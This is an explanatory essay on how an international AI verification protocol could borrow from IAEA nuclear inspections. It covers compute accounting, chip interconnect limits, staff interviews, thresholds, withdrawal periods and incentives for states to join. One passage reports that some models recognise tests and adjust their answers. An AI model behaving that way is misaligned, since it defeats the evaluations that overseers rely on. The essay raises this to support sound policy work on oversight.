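The 1997 grounds for access would suit data centres fairly well. Inspectors could choose any hall on a declared site, but could enter an ordinary warehouse only to resolve an open question. The evidence would be very different, though. In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at a site whose buildings had been gone for 16 years. Chips leave no comparable trace once removed, and an operator can stop a training run within minutes. An inspector who arrives after 24 hours' notice can count the chips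 but may learn nothing about what they were doing the day before.

Inspectors would therefore need records made while the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun some of them to check the log. The operator must then show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. One difficulty is that the reruns must happen in a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets.

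A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Engineers could link 128 chips closely to one another but allow very little data in or out of the group. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently use them in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the hardware but would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this method would require only minor changes to existing technology.

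The AI protocol should also give inspectors a right to interview staff, which the 1997 protocol does not expressly provide. Some employees would probably know about a large secret training run and might remember it long after the company had deleted the logs. Members would have to protect employees who spoke, or the interviews would reveal little.

Trade secrets would be harder to protect than in a nuclear workshop because inspectors may need to test a model's weights. These are the numbers that store what the model has learned, and they are among a company's most valuable secrets. The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier is a closer precedent than managed access. An AI version would run an agreed test on a model inside protected hardware and release only the result. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by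 a well-resourced state.

AI companies may lobby against a protocol before it is adopted. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

The test result might also be weaker evidence than it seems. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but Rost points out that a test can show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. He adds that some models can recognise tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their answers. Inspectors could reasonably certify that a developer had reported a training run and admitted the testers, but not that the model was safe.

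### Updating the lists and leaving

Members would have to revise the thresholds often, and for conflicting reasons. Belfield expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the leading models. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, a reason to lower it. The site threshold should be based on computing capacity and not just the number of chips, since 1,000 new chips may do the work of several thousand old ones.

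Article 16 of the 1997 protocol would be quick enough, but disagreement among governments has kept it from being useful. Under the illustrative AI protocol, the experts' changes would take effect unless a majority of the board objected, so disagreement short of a majority objection would not block them. Some governments would refuse to sign for that reason. They might accept the rule if the experts could revise only technical thresholds, not create new grounds for inspection.

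The three months' withdrawal notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be too short for AI, because a country with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. Twelve months would give other governments longer to respond, but a state determined to leave could still expel the inspectors on the first day. Any period of provisional application should have a fixed end date, since Iran twice halted open-ended provisional application during a dispute.

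### How many signatures would be enough?

*Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes the United States and China as dominating AI models, compute and applications. To see what this means for a protocol, suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 20 per cent and all other countries together 20 per cent.

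| Who joins | Number of states | Share of compute covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every UN member except the United States and China | 191 | 20% |
| Every UN member except the United States | 192 | 40% |
| Every UN member except China | 192 | 80% |
| Only the United States and China | 2 | 80% |

The protocol would not cover compute in countries that stay out, however many others sign. On these figures, signing up two countries would cover four times as much compute as signing up the other 191.

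The absence of one leading state could also lead the other to withdraw. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. If the United States stayed out and China then withdrew, coverage would fall from 40 per cent to 20.

Countries with smaller shares of the world's AI chips matter too. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a country with 5 per cent of them could carry out a 10²⁶-operation training run in about three days. A protocol between the United States and China would cover the largest programmes, but other countries could still train models above the threshold without telling anyone.

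Scher and Thiergart note that concentration does have an advantage, because fewer governments have to cooperate before monitoring becomes useful. The countries that make the chips could also help track them in places that had not joined. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the main ones. Inspectors could learn from their export reports roughly how many chips a non-member had bought, but not what it was doing with them.

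### Where governments stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls the AI Dialogue. The two governments' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but neither mentions verification. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

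The talks have at least partly gone ahead. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced that the dialogue had begun. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

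These agreements would not help inspectors much. An incident channel lets a government explain an accident but doesn't stop it from hiding one. A protocol based on counting chips is also poorly suited to verifying human control of weapons, which depends on software and military orders.

*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control. China has also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi's position is easier to reconcile with inspections than Trump's, but it does not commit China to accepting them.

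The clearest support for verification comes from other countries. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

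In *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a RIA Novosti interview published in July, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said he was no great supporter of "AI governance" because the technology is too complex for anyone to govern what is happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He prefers common criteria and minimum guarantees worked out with leading companies. Grossi was speaking about AI in general, not about a role for the IAEA. But Hans Blix spent years pressing governments to strengthen nuclear inspections, and an AI protocol has no such advocate at the agency.

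### What could persuade them to join?

Belfield would let only states that accepted inspections buy large quantities of the best chips. A government could not easily avoid this condition by stockpiling, because chips improve so quickly that its stock would soon be out of date.

This inducement should work better than similar conditions in nuclear trade, because chip buyers have fewer suppliers to choose from. Belfield cites between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list, whereas many steps in making advanced chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies.

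Chip access would appeal most to countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would not persuade the United States, which controls much of the supply. The equivalent incentive for China would be relief from American export controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how foreign buyers used their chips, the United States could replace some of its blanket bans and American companies could sell more. But Udinmwen notes that the United States was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies while the two presidents were reaching their agreement in Shenzhen.

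The offer will also lose value if China learns to make equally good chips. In 2024 Belfield thought that was years if not decades away. But the controls give China a strong reason to get there sooner, so the United States may have more to offer now than it will later.

Chip-producing countries would need to coordinate any such offer. One possible forum is Pax Silica, an alliance of countries with important chip and AI industries, which the Netherlands joined in the summer of 2026. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) emphasises economic security and resilient supply chains. The members could agree on common export terms, but they would first have to want inspections.

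The United States and China could offer each other reliable knowledge of what the other is building, which neither can buy. That may not seem worth the intrusion today. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in the 1960s. The discoveries in Iraq also changed governments' minds about nuclear inspections, but approving the protocol still took six years.

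### A voluntary layer or a treaty first?

If governments start with a voluntary layer, they can learn how to inspect data centres before their security depends on those inspections. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments, and many of those means do not exist yet. A group like the 21 countries could set up a chip registry, test the 128-chip limit and have inspectors try to detect staged violations. Their mistakes would do little harm, and the United States and China could later adopt whatever worked. The IAEA developed in much the same way, since it had existed for well over a decade before the Board approved INFCIRC/153.

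Those who want a treaty first can answer that governments have sometimes agreed on limits before they agreed on inspections. Belfield points out that the United States and the Soviet Union monitored their arms agreements of the early 1970s with satellites and intelligence, without on-site visits. A treaty would also create the duty that a protocol needs. If the willing countries moved first, they would take on the burden of inspection while the leading AI powers continued as before, and they could claim to have dealt with a problem they had done little to address. They would also have given up a concession they might have used in later talks.

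A weakness of the Cold War comparison is that satellites could count missile silos, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show what model it is training. The United States and China could agree to limits and still suspect each other of cheating, with no good way to check.

How far an opt-in protocol can go depends on what its members give up. A country that declares its chips and admits trial inspectors takes on some paperwork and some risk to trade secrets, but it doesn't fall behind a rival, so willing countries could begin now. A duty to submit the most advanced models to testing could delay their release, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that while the other is free to go ahead. That duty would need a binding treaty first, though the treaty could start with just those two countries.
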